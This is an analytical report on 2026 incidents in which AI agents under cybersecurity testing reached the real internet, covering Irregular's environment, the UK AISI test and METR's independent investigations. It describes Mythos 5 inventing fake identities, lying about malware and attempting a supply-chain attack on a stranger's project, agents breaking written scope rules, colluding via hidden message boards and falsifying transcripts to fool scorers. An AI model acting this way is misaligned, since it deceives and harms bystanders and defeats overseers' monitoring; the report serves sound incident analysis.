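Anthropic then built a simulated test with the same kinds of fault and ran several models in it. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of attempts, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in roughly 30%. These figures are hard to apply to real incidents because the newer models took these actions only after stating, correctly this time, that their surroundings were simulated.

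### OpenAI, Meta and Google

On 29 July, two days after hearing from Anthropic, Irregular told OpenAI that OpenAI's models had also reached the internet. OpenAI reported on 4 August that one of its models had broken into a real website whose address matched the fictional target's name, then found credentials and used them to operate the site. OpenAI didn't name the model. Irregular had found no effect beyond the site's own data but was still investigating.

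Meta's case became public through an exclusive in The Information, *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, and Meta confirmed it on Wednesday 5 August, according to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). A Meta spokesperson blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular" in a statement to CNN, which Willison (2026) quotes in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*. Meta gave few details and promised "a full retrospective once we have all the facts", as quoted in The New York Times' *How do you safely test ‘superhuman’ AI models?*. Two days after the confirmation, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) sent Meta a letter questioning its safeguards, its monitoring and how it decides to relax a model's protections for testing.

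Google stayed silent for much longer, until 18 September, when it confirmed a Wall Street Journal report that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems in May during a test run by Irregular. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) relays the Journal's account. The model had again been looking for a fictional company with a real company's name. It got into one company's systems by guessing passwords and into the other two with credentials it found in a public repository. It reportedly took no information (Kerns, 2026, *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*).

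The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) reported that Google had known since the end of July and had decided the incidents did not require public disclosure. Google's arguments have some force. According to Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026), Google said that it had made sure the three companies knew, that the companies had suffered no damage, and that the model had stopped once it determined the systems were real. Anthropic had also published the main technical lesson by 30 July, so other evaluators lost little by not hearing it from Google. But anyone judging Irregular's record, including its other clients, had an incomplete list of failures for seven weeks.

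Google also said that it did not consider the model misaligned. Anthropic had made a similar judgement in July but withdrew it after studying its transcripts more closely. Gemini's decision to stop may be a good sign, but the research model's decision to stop had also looked like one until Anthropic reran that model.

Adding up these reports does not give a reliable count of victims. Irregular says that models from several customers attacked the same real domain, so Anthropic, OpenAI and others may each have counted the same company. If so, rival developers' models broke into that company repeatedly because Irregular had unknowingly used its name.

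### Who knew what, and when

| Date in 2026 | Event | Who learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| January | An early Claude Opus 4.6 breaks into real systems | Nobody, as far as is known |
| April | The earliest of the incidents in Anthropic's July report | Nobody, as far as is known |
| May | Gemini enters three companies' systems | Nobody, as far as is known |
| 21 July | OpenAI reports the Hugging Face break-in | The public |
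| 23 and 24 July | Anthropic finds three incidents | Anthropic |
| 27 July | Anthropic sends out notices | Irregular and the victims Anthropic could reach |
| 29 July | Irregular notifies OpenAI | OpenAI |
| End of July | Google hears about the Gemini incidents | Google |
| 30 July | Anthropic publishes its report | The public |
| 4 August | OpenAI publishes its account | The public |
| 5 August | Meta confirms a press report | The public |
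| 14 August | Irregular publishes its post-mortem | The public |
| August | Anthropic finds the January incident | Anthropic |
| September | Anthropic publishes the January incident | The public |
| 18 September | Google confirms a press report | The public |

Anthropic and OpenAI acted quickly once they knew about a problem. Anthropic notified the victims it could reach within three days and published after six. OpenAI also published six days after Irregular notified it. Irregular published its own post 18 days after Anthropic notified it.

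Detection was far slower. Anthropic found its April incident after roughly three to four months and its January incident after six to eight. Irregular ran the environment throughout but learned of the problem from a client, which found it only because another developer's report had prompted a search. Without the Hugging Face break-in, the connection might have stayed open for months longer.

### Why the connection was open

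The companies agree that the tests should have been offline but describe the fault differently. Anthropic attributed it to a "misunderstanding" with Irregular in one passage of its July report and to a "misconfiguration" in another. A misconfiguration means that somebody set up the machines wrongly, whereas a misunderstanding suggests that they may have worked as Irregular intended but not as Anthropic believed.

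A person familiar with the matter told Sabin that the developers and Irregular had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards, so each side had its own idea of how the "typically internet-enabled evaluations" would run. Dan Lahav, Irregular's chief executive, said at a conference on 3 November that Irregular had not configured the isolation controls for these tests, and he cited time pressure, according to EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access*.

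Both accounts would be true if Irregular's environment was online by default. A developer that wanted an offline test would then depend on an engineer remembering to switch the connection off. A safer design would keep every test offline unless someone requested a connection, so that forgetting would cause a failed test instead of a break-in.

Anthropic acknowledged that it could have caught the error too. Either company could have checked the connections before the tests began, watched the logs during the tests or read more of the transcripts afterwards. Each of the seven runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours, so checking the network logs every few hours might have let the companies stop some of them early. Reading the transcripts before the results were due was less practical, because Irregular usually has only two or three days and a 34-hour run takes up much of that time.

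### Irregular's post-mortem

Irregular published *Addressing Recent Incidents* on Friday 14 August. The company said that all the public disclosures stemmed from a single fault, that it had fixed the fault before the first disclosure, and that the affected parties had been notified. It promised a white paper on how to run such tests securely. The Record quoted several specialists who found the post evasive. Zack Korman, who runs an AI security company, called it "full of excuses".

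Irregular wrote that the issue came from "a single evaluation scenario" and that the disclosures were not "materially separate incidents". Anthropic had reported two weeks earlier that each of its three incidents involved a different scenario. All three had the open connection in common, but the matching name had nothing to do with the harmful package on PyPI or the search across 9,000 targets. Irregular's post doesn't discuss the package or the search, so an engineer who read only the post might fix the names in a test and leave the connection open.

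Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, similarly told The Record that a shared root cause is not the same as a single incident. He also accused Irregular of contradicting itself by referring to "many different" incidents elsewhere in the post. That criticism is weaker, because the passage he cites concerns internet access across the industry and probably includes the incidents at AISI and OpenAI.

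Irregular never gave a total, only phrases such as "a handful of cases". It put the rate at fewer than 1 in 10,000 "advanced simulations", without defining the term or saying how many it had run. Anthropic's July figures work out at about 1 in 23,500, which seems to support Irregular's claim, but Anthropic's 141,006 runs may include tests that Irregular did not build. If Irregular had built only a tenth of them, the rate for its own tests would be about 1 in 2,350, well above 1 in 10,000.

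Irregular's explanation of the company name is also unsatisfying. It blamed "human oversight", then added that the real domain was not widely known, and later warned that new domains appear all the time. Woodward objected that these are different causes and that Irregular's proposed remedy, repeated checks, would deal only with a domain that appeared after the test was written. Human oversight and an obscure domain could both have played a part, but obscurity is a poor excuse, because a search of the domain registers finds a little-known domain as easily as a famous one. Irregular could also have registered the fictional company's domain itself, which usually costs a few pounds a year, so that nobody else could own it.

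Irregular had a stronger argument when it said that cyber tests are hard to monitor. Justin Elze of the security consultancy TrustedSec replied that this was "essentially the job they're supposed to be performing". In a test that is meant to be offline, a simple alarm can also detect any outside connection other than those to the few known addresses the test needs. Any such connection is a fault, so the monitor doesn't have to judge whether it looks like an attack.

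The post reassures readers that Irregular had no evidence of a breach of any customer's systems. That may well be true, but the victims were not customers. Woodward thought the sentence could mislead readers because of where it appeared.

Irregular deserves more credit than it received for how it handled notification. The post states that Irregular "ensured that the affected parties were notified", although The Record reported that Irregular had not said whether they had been told. The post leaves out who told them and when. Irregular also notified OpenAI promptly, two days after hearing from Anthropic.

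The worst problem came to light only in September. A week before the post, a reporter had asked Irregular whether the fault had affected any other clients. Martin (2026) reported in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* that a spokesperson said the investigation was ongoing and declined to give details. On 14 August, Irregular wrote that it had timed its post "to follow public comments from all relevant customers". Google had not commented publicly and did not do so for another five weeks, although Irregular later told Sabin that it had notified all the relevant developers in late July.

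Readers of Irregular's August post would naturally have concluded that only Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta were affected, although its statement that the timing had allowed "some of the relevant parties" to finish their disclosures left room for others. The post also mentions a model that strayed to a site with a similar name and found publicly posted credentials. This is closer to what Google confirmed in September than to anything Anthropic, OpenAI or Meta had described.

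Instead of writing "all relevant customers", Irregular could have said that it was unable to discuss every client, which would have been accurate and still protected Google. Irregular may have owed Google confidentiality, and publishing a total might have led reporters to look for a fourth developer, but neither concern required the wording it chose.

Irregular also concluded that the incident revealed nothing notable about any particular model's behaviour, because the real site was so poorly protected that most leading models could have broken in. That is a reasonable conclusion about the models' hacking ability, but it does not address whether a model carries on after recognising a real victim. Anthropic later judged that carrying on was a serious fault in Opus 4.7.

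### Repairs and promised reports

Woodward's broadest complaint was that "nothing in the post is falsifiable by an outside reader". Irregular didn't say when the failures happened. It also set no deadlines for its fixes, named no one responsible for them and gave no way to measure whether they worked. CyberScoop's *Irregular says 'human oversight' responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents* also noted the lack of detail about what the company had fixed. Irregular said it had disabled the affected test, reviewed the logs and added safeguards. It said it was also expanding its manual review and setting up an internal team to challenge its assumptions about containment.

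A week before Irregular's post, Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reported, citing an unnamed source, that Irregular had cut off internet access for all the models it tested and would not restore it until it had a new way to contain them. This was the most concrete repair. It would address the common cause directly, and an outsider with access to the environment could verify it. Irregular didn't mention it in the post.

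Omer Nevo, Irregular's co-founder and chief technology officer, defended the company in Calcalist's *We still have a lot to improve*. He said Irregular had investigated what happened and "what all the effects were", and was shifting its focus to helping the industry prepare for stronger models. But the post had described the audit as still under way, and the public did not yet know about Google.

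Irregular could supply the missing details in the white paper. OpenAI had mentioned the paper on 4 August and planned to take part. On 3 November, EconoTimes reported that Irregular was still preparing it and had not announced a publication date.

Meta has since given a fuller account of its own incident. EconoTimes, citing Meta, reports that an unreleased version of the company's Muse Spark 1.1 model exploited a flaw in early July, accessed information and changed a website's database, and that Meta's security team reviewed more than 10,000 records of the model's activity. EconoTimes doesn't say whether these details come from the retrospective Meta promised in August.

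## The UK AI Security Institute's incident of July 2026

Mythos 5 also attacked outsiders during a test at AISI, which had given it internet access on purpose. The test began on 25 July 2026, two days after Anthropic had found suspicious transcripts and stopped its own cyber tests. If Anthropic had immediately warned everyone who was testing Mythos 5, AISI might have postponed its test.

### The test and the 19 actions

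AISI was comparing an existing cyber range with a new one. It tested seven models in 122 runs, with internet access and with the developers' cyber classifiers turned off. According to OpenAI, the agents had to break into three connected simulated environments and retrieve a flag. The prompt listed the networks they could attack and several systems they had to leave alone. AISI wanted to measure how well the agents could hack, not whether they would respect these limits.

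In 10 of the runs, agents acted outside the permitted scope of the task, which AISI calls taking "unsanctioned actions". AISI counted 19 such actions on the live internet, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Its post does not name the other five models.

The most serious run lasted 34.5 hours. Mythos 5 first tried permitted methods and failed, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). It then concluded that the practice network took software from GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and picked a project there. The project belonged to a real developer who had nothing to do with the test.

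Mythos 5 proposed a change to the project that would have added harmful code. If the maintainer, who decides which changes to accept, had approved it, the code could have reached anyone who used the software. Security specialists call this a supply-chain attack because it reaches victims through software they already trust.

The agent invented several people to get the change approved. It posed as an independent reviewer to vouch for the code, and emailed the maintainers under other false names to urge them to accept it. When a GitHub user warned publicly that the change contained malware, the agent denied it. It later falsely claimed that the code was an honest mistake and that it had fixed the problem, then tried to get a new version in unnoticed. The maintainer never accepted the change.

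A member of the public grew suspicious of other code the agent had posted and ran it in an isolated container. Mythos 5 briefly controlled that container and looked for GitHub login details but found none, according to Chaos Labs' *When Cyber Agents Go Off-Script*.

Mythos 5 went out of scope in eight other runs, which Anthropic also examined. XenoSpectrum reports that the findings included a fake payment page that spread malware and an attempt to log in to a real developer's account. GPT-5.6 Sol took its two actions in a single run. It used a GitHub credential that another developer's agent, evidently Mythos 5, had left in public. It also put attack code meant for the practice network on a server that anyone on the internet could reach. OpenAI says the server setup did not work and there is no evidence of outside contact with it.

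### Why AISI says there was no sandbox escape

The agents reached GitHub over a connection that AISI had opened for them, so AISI is right that this was not a sandbox escape. AISI also reports that no agent tried to break out of its virtual machine or attack AISI's other systems.

One of Anthropic's findings casts some doubt on the second statement. In six of the eight other runs, according to XenoSpectrum, Mythos 5 repeatedly tried to guess the evaluation computer's password. The guesses hardly count as an attack on AISI if that computer was the virtual machine AISI had given the agent to work on. But if it was any other AISI machine, the August statement needs correcting.

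Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, was surprised that AISI had not restricted network access at all. Given the unrestricted access and the missing classifiers, he found the attacks "entirely unsurprising". The effect on the maintainer was the same whether the agent had broken out or AISI had left its network access unrestricted.

### How often agents went out of scope

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine Mythos 5 runs included unsanctioned actions, which leaves one for GPT-5.6 Sol.

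| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share of runs | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 20.9% | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2.9% | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| All seven | 122 | 10 | 8.2% | 19 |

About one in five Mythos 5 runs went out of scope, but that is not the chance that Mythos 5 will attack a stranger in ordinary work, or even in another hacking test. Some prompts prohibited the agent from using a network it needed to solve the challenge, which made going out of scope more likely. Some agents with correct instructions also went out of scope, but AISI didn't say how many in its post, so readers can't calculate a separate rate for those runs.

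The runs also influenced one another. One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge and explaining how to reuse its accounts, and later agents found and used them. This makes a figure like 20.9% harder to interpret, because the runs were not independent. If one agent opens an account with a stranger's service and posts the password publicly, and three later agents find it and log in, the count rises by four runs even though only one agent thought of opening the account. GPT-5.6 Sol's only bad run relied partly on something similar left by an earlier agent, so it might have had no bad runs if AISI had tested it alone.

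The other five models had no incidents, but this is weak evidence that they go out of scope less often than Mythos 5, because they had only about nine runs each on average. A model that went out of scope as often as Mythos 5 would complete nine independent runs without an incident about 12% of the time (0.791^9 ≈ 0.12).

The count of 19 actions is an even weaker measure of frequency, because most of them belonged to one sustained effort by one agent and the total depends on how AISI separated one action from the next.

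### Three days to detect, one hour to contain

On the morning of Tuesday 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. The testing team began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and soon found the harmful change on GitHub. AISI stopped all related tests and blocked internal access to the most capable models. Within an hour of the alert, it had ended every run and isolated the machines.

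The unsanctioned activity had begun on 25 July, about three days before it was detected, and two of those days were a weekend. Detection could easily have taken longer, because the alarm responded to Mythos 5's use of Tor to get around restrictions on GitHub, not to the attack itself. An agent attacking the same project over an ordinary connection might have looked as if it were downloading a tool.

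AISI may also have acted too late to interrupt the worst run. XenoSpectrum reports that this run ended when Mythos 5 reached its token limit, the maximum amount of text it could process. If so, the GitHub user who warned about the malware probably noticed it before AISI did.

AISI told OpenAI on 3 August, six days after the 28 July alert, and published its report on 4 August. It had to review all 122 runs, so it may not have known about GPT-5.6 Sol's part until some time after the alert. Still, a brief early warning would have let OpenAI check its other tests of the same model sooner.

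AISI also notified GitHub before publishing its post. Together they removed what the agents had left behind and notified the users Mythos 5 had interacted with. AISI says it contacted other affected parties too, but its post gives no dates for any of these notices or for when it told Anthropic. It is therefore unknown how long the maintainer waited to learn that the strange messages came from a government test, which is the delay that matters most.

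### The causes AISI admitted

AISI wrote that its design choices and configurations had "to some degree" enabled the behaviour. It listed five possible contributing factors in its technical report, according to Out-Law, the news service of the law firm Pinsent Masons. In its public post, AISI named the faulty prompts, the lack of instructions about what agents must not do online, the open connection, the absence of live monitoring and the outdated judgement of the risk.

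The post puts the agent's persistence first among the causes. Nobody told Mythos 5 to deceive anyone, and AISI describes the deception as a by-product of pursuing the task. But an evaluator that tests for dangerous abilities has to expect persistent models. The open connection, which AISI controlled, was the only cause that all 19 actions required.

How much the missing instructions mattered is less clear. XenoSpectrum reports that in 10 Mythos 5 runs, the faulty prompt explicitly put the network needed to reach the flag off limits, and the model tried to attack it anyway in seven. These 10 runs are separate from the 10 with unsanctioned actions on the internet. They show that Mythos 5 would break a written rule to get the flag, so a rule against posting on GitHub might have failed too.

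### What limited the harm

AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm. It credits the maintainer who refused the code and the member of the public who opened the suspicious code in isolation. It also acknowledges that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that this depended on people's vigilance, because no technical barrier would have reliably stopped a more capable agent.

The choice of target probably also limited the harm. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), AISI's later study of the incident, quotes answers in which the model calls the project a "tiny hobby repo" and mentions two or three downloads per release. If those answers are accurate, few people would have installed the harmful code even if the maintainer had accepted it. But Mythos 5 had found the project by searching GitHub for words that matched the theme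 of the exercise, so a different theme could have led it to software with thousands of users.

Although there is no evidence of harm, strangers spent time examining malware and arguing with an agent that lied to them, and GitHub had to help clean up. According to Chaos Labs, Mythos 5 created 145 repositories (storage areas for code) on GitHub in a separate run.

### Why Mythos 5 kept going

AISI and Anthropic each published a study of the model's behaviour on 23 October. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) quotes Anthropic's first response, which called for a "broader conversation" about how to test capable agents safely. In October, Anthropic spoke more directly about its own model, calling the use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty", according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026).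 Anthropic considered the case about as serious as the one in which Mythos 5 published a harmful package during Irregular's test.

AISI (2026) presented its study as a supplement to better security, since a test environment must prevent models from causing harm "regardless of whether they behave as expected". The two organisations discussed their findings with each other. AISI is also giving METR the transcripts for an independent review.

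The study by Järviniemi and colleagues uses compaction, a feature of long tasks. A model can process only so much text at once, so it periodically summarizes its work and continues from the summary. In the incident, Mythos 5's summary described real people with words such as "persona", so the model continued from a text that presented its mistake as if it were an established fact.

The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the harmful code and replaced the misleading words. They added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test. They let the model continue from the edited summary, with another program simulating the responses so that nothing reached the internet. Separately, they asked the model whether the attack was in scope and whether it would harm a real person.

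With about four additions, Mythos 5 more often than not answered correctly that the attack was harmful and out of scope. But with all 16 additions, it continued the attack in all 25 trials. AISI counted preparing an attack as continuing it, so some of these trials may have stopped short of an attempt. An evaluator who had only interviewed Mythos 5 about its ethics would have been wrongly reassured. Five of the other six models in this comparison also frequently attacked after stating that the attack would hurt someone, though for three of them the gap between answers and actions nearly vanished when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real.

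The researchers then added a section that told Mythos 5 not to attack. It still did so in three of 25 trials (12%). A clear ban might have prevented many such attacks, which makes its absence from the July prompt look worse. The ban in the faulty prompts had failed far more often, perhaps because the model could not finish the task without breaking it. Even a 12% failure rate is too high for an evaluator to rely on a written rule while the connection stays open.

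When the researchers asked whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5 often argued that the person was simulated, and its arguments were poor. The most common one, in 90% of responses, was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but many human programmers use such files. Another was that a proper exercise would never require attacking a real stranger, so the maintainer had to be fictional. That argument depends on the attack being part of the exercise, which was in doubt.

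The model had reasoned better about its surroundings during the original run. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes its conclusion that GitHub was probably "genuinely real". The model still treated the developers as part of the exercise.

Järviniemi and colleagues think Mythos 5 engaged in "motivated reasoning", because all the clearly invalid arguments they found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Less capable Claude models made fewer of these errors, which suggests that a lack of ability was not the cause. The researchers suspect that training favoured models whose conclusions helped them finish a task, whether or not the evidence supported those conclusions, but they didn't have enough information about Anthropic's training to check this.

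Depending on the model, 11% to 57% of the attacking trials contained explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems, so a monitor that relies on such reasoning would miss many attacks.

### Why newer models did better

To find out whether other models would do the same, AISI built 100 simulated hacking challenges. Each began with a summary of failed attempts, which put the model at the point where an agent might start looking for another way in. AISI measured how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to somebody outside the challenge, and examined the reasons models gave for not doing so.

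| Model | Simulated runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason given for holding back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
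| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The 60% for Mythos 5 is not comparable with the 20.9% from July, because the simulated runs started after legitimate attempts had failed. The figure for Opus 4.8 may be too low, because 153 of its 200 runs reached the limit on text length before the test was due to end.

The newer Claude models did far better than Mythos 5, and AISI and Anthropic differ on the reason. Anthropic suggests that improved alignment training may have contributed, according to XenoSpectrum. Järviniemi and colleagues are not confident of this, because the newer Claude models also suspected much more often that they were being tested for alignment, meaning whether a model acts as intended and respects its limits. Mythos 5 mentioned this possibility in only 2% of runs. Models that suspect such a test generally don't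 attack, so a low attack rate could mean that a model has better values or only that it recognises the test.

The reasons in the table seem to support Anthropic's view. The newer Claude models mostly held back because an attack would be harmful or out of scope, while Mythos 5 was more often stopped by obstacles such as being unable to open an account. But a model that had recognised the test could give the same reason even if that wasn't why it held back. Better training and greater awareness of being tested may both have played a part, and the published results don't separate them. A test that models could not tell apart from real work would help to do so, provided that its connection to the outside was sealed.

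OpenAI's newer models, by contrast, behaved worse than its older ones, as AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) had reported in September. GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver malicious code, but mostly because of practical obstacles, so its 0% rate is less reassuring than Opus 5.5's. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to in 7% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 32%.

GPT-6 Astra's result is also hard to interpret because in 89% of runs the model correctly stated that the results of its actions were fabricated. A model that thinks its victims are fake may attack more freely than it would in reality, or it may hold back if it suspects that its conduct is being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues point out that GPT-6 Astra's attacks broke its instructions even within the simulation. They recommend taking such behaviour seriously even when a model says it is in a simulation, because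 Mythos 5 said the same about a real person.

### Was the test working as intended?

AISI wrote in August that this was "precisely the kind of behaviour AISI exists to uncover" and that it had surfaced in a controlled evaluation. Scientific American reports that AISI considered it the clearest example it had seen of an agent using sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without being specifically instructed to. The discovery led to the simulated test, which AISI used on GPT-6 Astra before that model's release.

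However, AISI had set out to compare two cyber ranges and measure hacking ability, and it learned of the attack from a general alarm about unusual traffic. It controlled the practice networks but not what the agents did on GitHub. Anthropic had already deployed Mythos 5 in June, so the test did not protect the public from an unreleased danger, although the deployed model had safeguards that AISI had switched off for the test.

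The maintainer and the other GitHub users had not agreed to take part. The developers had given AISI permission to test their models, but they could not consent for these users. Consent was also the issue in the dispute that led to the arrest of Coalfire's testers. AISI's test benefited the institute, the developers and eventually the public, but a few people who knew nothing about it bore the immediate risk.

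AISI could reply that it would not have known what to simulate without the real incident, and that real attacks are better evidence than simulated ones. Both points have some force, but neither is a reason to give the agents access to the whole internet. AISI could have set up its own project on GitHub, asked colleagues to play the maintainers and blocked the agents from posting anywhere else.

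## Independent investigation of the incidents, August to December 2026

An organization that discloses its own incidents decides which events count, which records to search and how to add up the results, so even an honest disclosure can be wrong. Anthropic's July count, for example, left out an incident. The company found it, and corrected the count, only when it collected transcripts in preparation for an outside review by METR.

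Organisations that share responsibility for a failure may also investigate it together. Anthropic conducted its July review "in collaboration with Irregular". Involving Irregular made technical sense because it knew the test environment, but the findings could have harmed both companies. AISI's incident has had a somewhat better check, since Anthropic separately analysed its model's runs and reported password guessing that doesn't quite match AISI's August account. But Anthropic was judging its own model, so it wasn't neutral either.

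By early December 2026, METR had published one investigation of that summer's containment failures. It covered OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face, which began in a developer's own test rather than an evaluator's, but the case shows what an independent investigation involves.

### How METR investigated OpenAI

METR and OpenAI agreed on the terms on 29 July, eight days after OpenAI's disclosure. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, then worked on OpenAI's premises. They had planned two days there, but OpenAI invited them back twice, for a total of six days. They published their findings on 26 August (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

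METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models to analyse the records. That use was worth about $400,000, or roughly $300 per transcript, so an investigator without the developer's help would need a large budget.

OpenAI set the period under investigation, 26 June to 13 July, and the two sides agreed on seven questions. Six resembled questions METR had proposed publicly the day before. OpenAI asked for the other one, which was whether the test itself had contributed to the agents' behaviour. This was a fair question, because an estimated 30 to 40% of the programs in the test could not be attacked in the required way, and agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. But its answer was also likely to shift some of the blame away from the model.

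The agreement did not cover how training had produced the behaviour, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether OpenAI's safeguards and repairs were adequate. The dates set in the agreement also excluded other relevant events. OpenAI said that agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May, and that they continued to compromise its own systems after 13 July.

For the first two visits, OpenAI gave the investigators about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators pointed out that this set was incomplete. OpenAI then added 1,196 transcripts, some of them duplicates, from a simple search for agents that had used the main message board. The new material led the investigators to revise their account significantly. Until the third visit, for example, they thought "PHASEONE" meant a stage of a project, but it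 was the name of an agent that had organised much of the work.

To test whether the larger set was complete, the investigators picked 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. They concluded that agents in their set had produced well over 95% of the relevant messages. Other investigators could copy this method. However, both the messages and the transcripts came from OpenAI, and the investigators could request data but not search OpenAI's systems, so the check would not reveal a run that was missing from both records.

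Wijk and colleagues also interviewed nine OpenAI researchers, but they could not use the unreleased model behind about 95% of the agents. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. Wijk and colleagues could therefore read what the model had done but could not rerun it from chosen points in a transcript. Rerunning models in this way was one of several methods that led Anthropic to revise its view of its own models.

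### How far the records could be trusted

About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, OpenAI had reported that the agents broke in to steal solutions to the test. The outside investigators concluded instead that the agents broke in mainly to find out how the test was scored.

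It also found that agents had falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts, so that the record showed one command when the agent had run another. All the examples the investigators found were small, obvious experiments aimed at fooling an automated scorer, not people. But skilful falsification would be harder to spot, so the true share may be higher. Most transcripts also lacked a small part of the agent's activity.

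Evaluators and their clients have mostly counted incidents by reading transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) states that Claude never tried to conceal evidence in the four incidents it covers. That is probably right, but an agent that had successfully concealed its actions would leave the same impression. Evaluators can reduce this doubt by keeping network logs on a machine the agent cannot reach and comparing them with the transcript. In October METR argued that tools for observing agents should count as "security-critical infrastructure", according to the summary in its *Updates*.

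The investigators had more than a thousand very long transcripts, too many to read themselves, so they gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. About 5% of the agents in the attack ran the same model. The reviewing agents made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reviewing. One agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change under an innocent description, and its reviewer did not make clear that this was deceptive. Wijk and colleagues could not rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol had lied to them, though they noticed no instance of it. A model from another developer would have had no part in the attack, but using one might have meant sending OpenAI's secrets to a competitor.

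### The objection to OpenAI's terms

OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the report. METR kept the right to describe the scope and terms of the work, and the report opens with a statement that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, apart from removals noted in the text. OpenAI allowed 30 direct quotations from the models' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the investigators' private report to the company. The investigators paraphrased some of the others and marked the paraphrases. They also changed the public report's structure, emphasis and tone after comments from OpenAI.

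Critics objected that nobody should call a report independent if its subject limits the questions, supplies the evidence and can edit the text. They added that METR needs OpenAI's goodwill to be invited back. Wijk and colleagues concede much of this in a footnote, writing that METR relies on strong working relationships with companies and that they worried about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in future. These concerns affected their "judgment calls" during drafting and redaction, but they stand by their conclusions.

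The footnote is a reason to trust the report's facts more than its tone. Many of the facts embarrassed OpenAI, and METR could not easily have softened a figure such as 700 attacking agents. The criticism of the scope is harder to answer, because readers learn nothing about the questions OpenAI did not agree to, however candid the report is about the seven it covers.

### The reviews of Anthropic and AISI

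METR's agreement with Anthropic is broader. It covers all four incidents in Irregular's environment and gives METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. METR can also speak to Anthropic's employees, who may share confidential information. The initial term is eight weeks, and the two sides can agree to extend it. Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as it considers necessary.

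Anthropic had signed the agreement by 9 September. If the eight weeks had started by then, they ended by 4 November. Neither organisation has announced an end or an extension, and no findings were public in early December 2026. METR's list of updates included no findings in late November, but this is weak evidence by itself because the list also omits the OpenAI report.

There are no public findings from the review of AISI's incident either. AISI published its own study on 23 October, and so far the only accounts based on AISI's transcripts come from AISI and the developers whose models it was testing.

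Even a thorough review arranged by Anthropic would miss some of Irregular's incidents. Irregular also ran tests in which models from OpenAI, Meta and Google entered real systems, and Anthropic cannot give METR the transcripts of those tests. An investigator would need Irregular's own records or the cooperation of every client to establish how many incidents Irregular had, and out of how many runs.

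### METR's own independence

METR says its highest priority is to keep its assessments of companies accurate and impartial, and its policy is to reduce conflicts of interest and disclose any that remain. It takes no payment from developers, but it still depends on their goodwill for free access, which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's. It said that a suitable evaluator should, among other things, hold no shares in the developer and not depend on it financially or operationally. On a strict reading, METR would have trouble meeting that condition.

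METR's other recent reviews of Anthropic show how much the terms can differ. They concern the company's assessments of risk, not the incidents.

| Subject of METR's review | What the developer could do | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Hugging Face break-in, August | Redact non-public information | Removed some technical details and limited quotations |
| Anthropic's report on misalignment risks, October | Redact anything or veto publication | Made no redactions |
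| AI's effect on the pace of Anthropic's research, November | Redact non-public information | Removed most of the evidence METR found most informative |

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that the harshest terms led to no redactions. They worked only from Anthropic's internal risk report, so there may have been little to remove, and METR expects different terms in future. A veto is still a serious problem even if nobody has used it, because the public might never hear of a review that a developer blocked.

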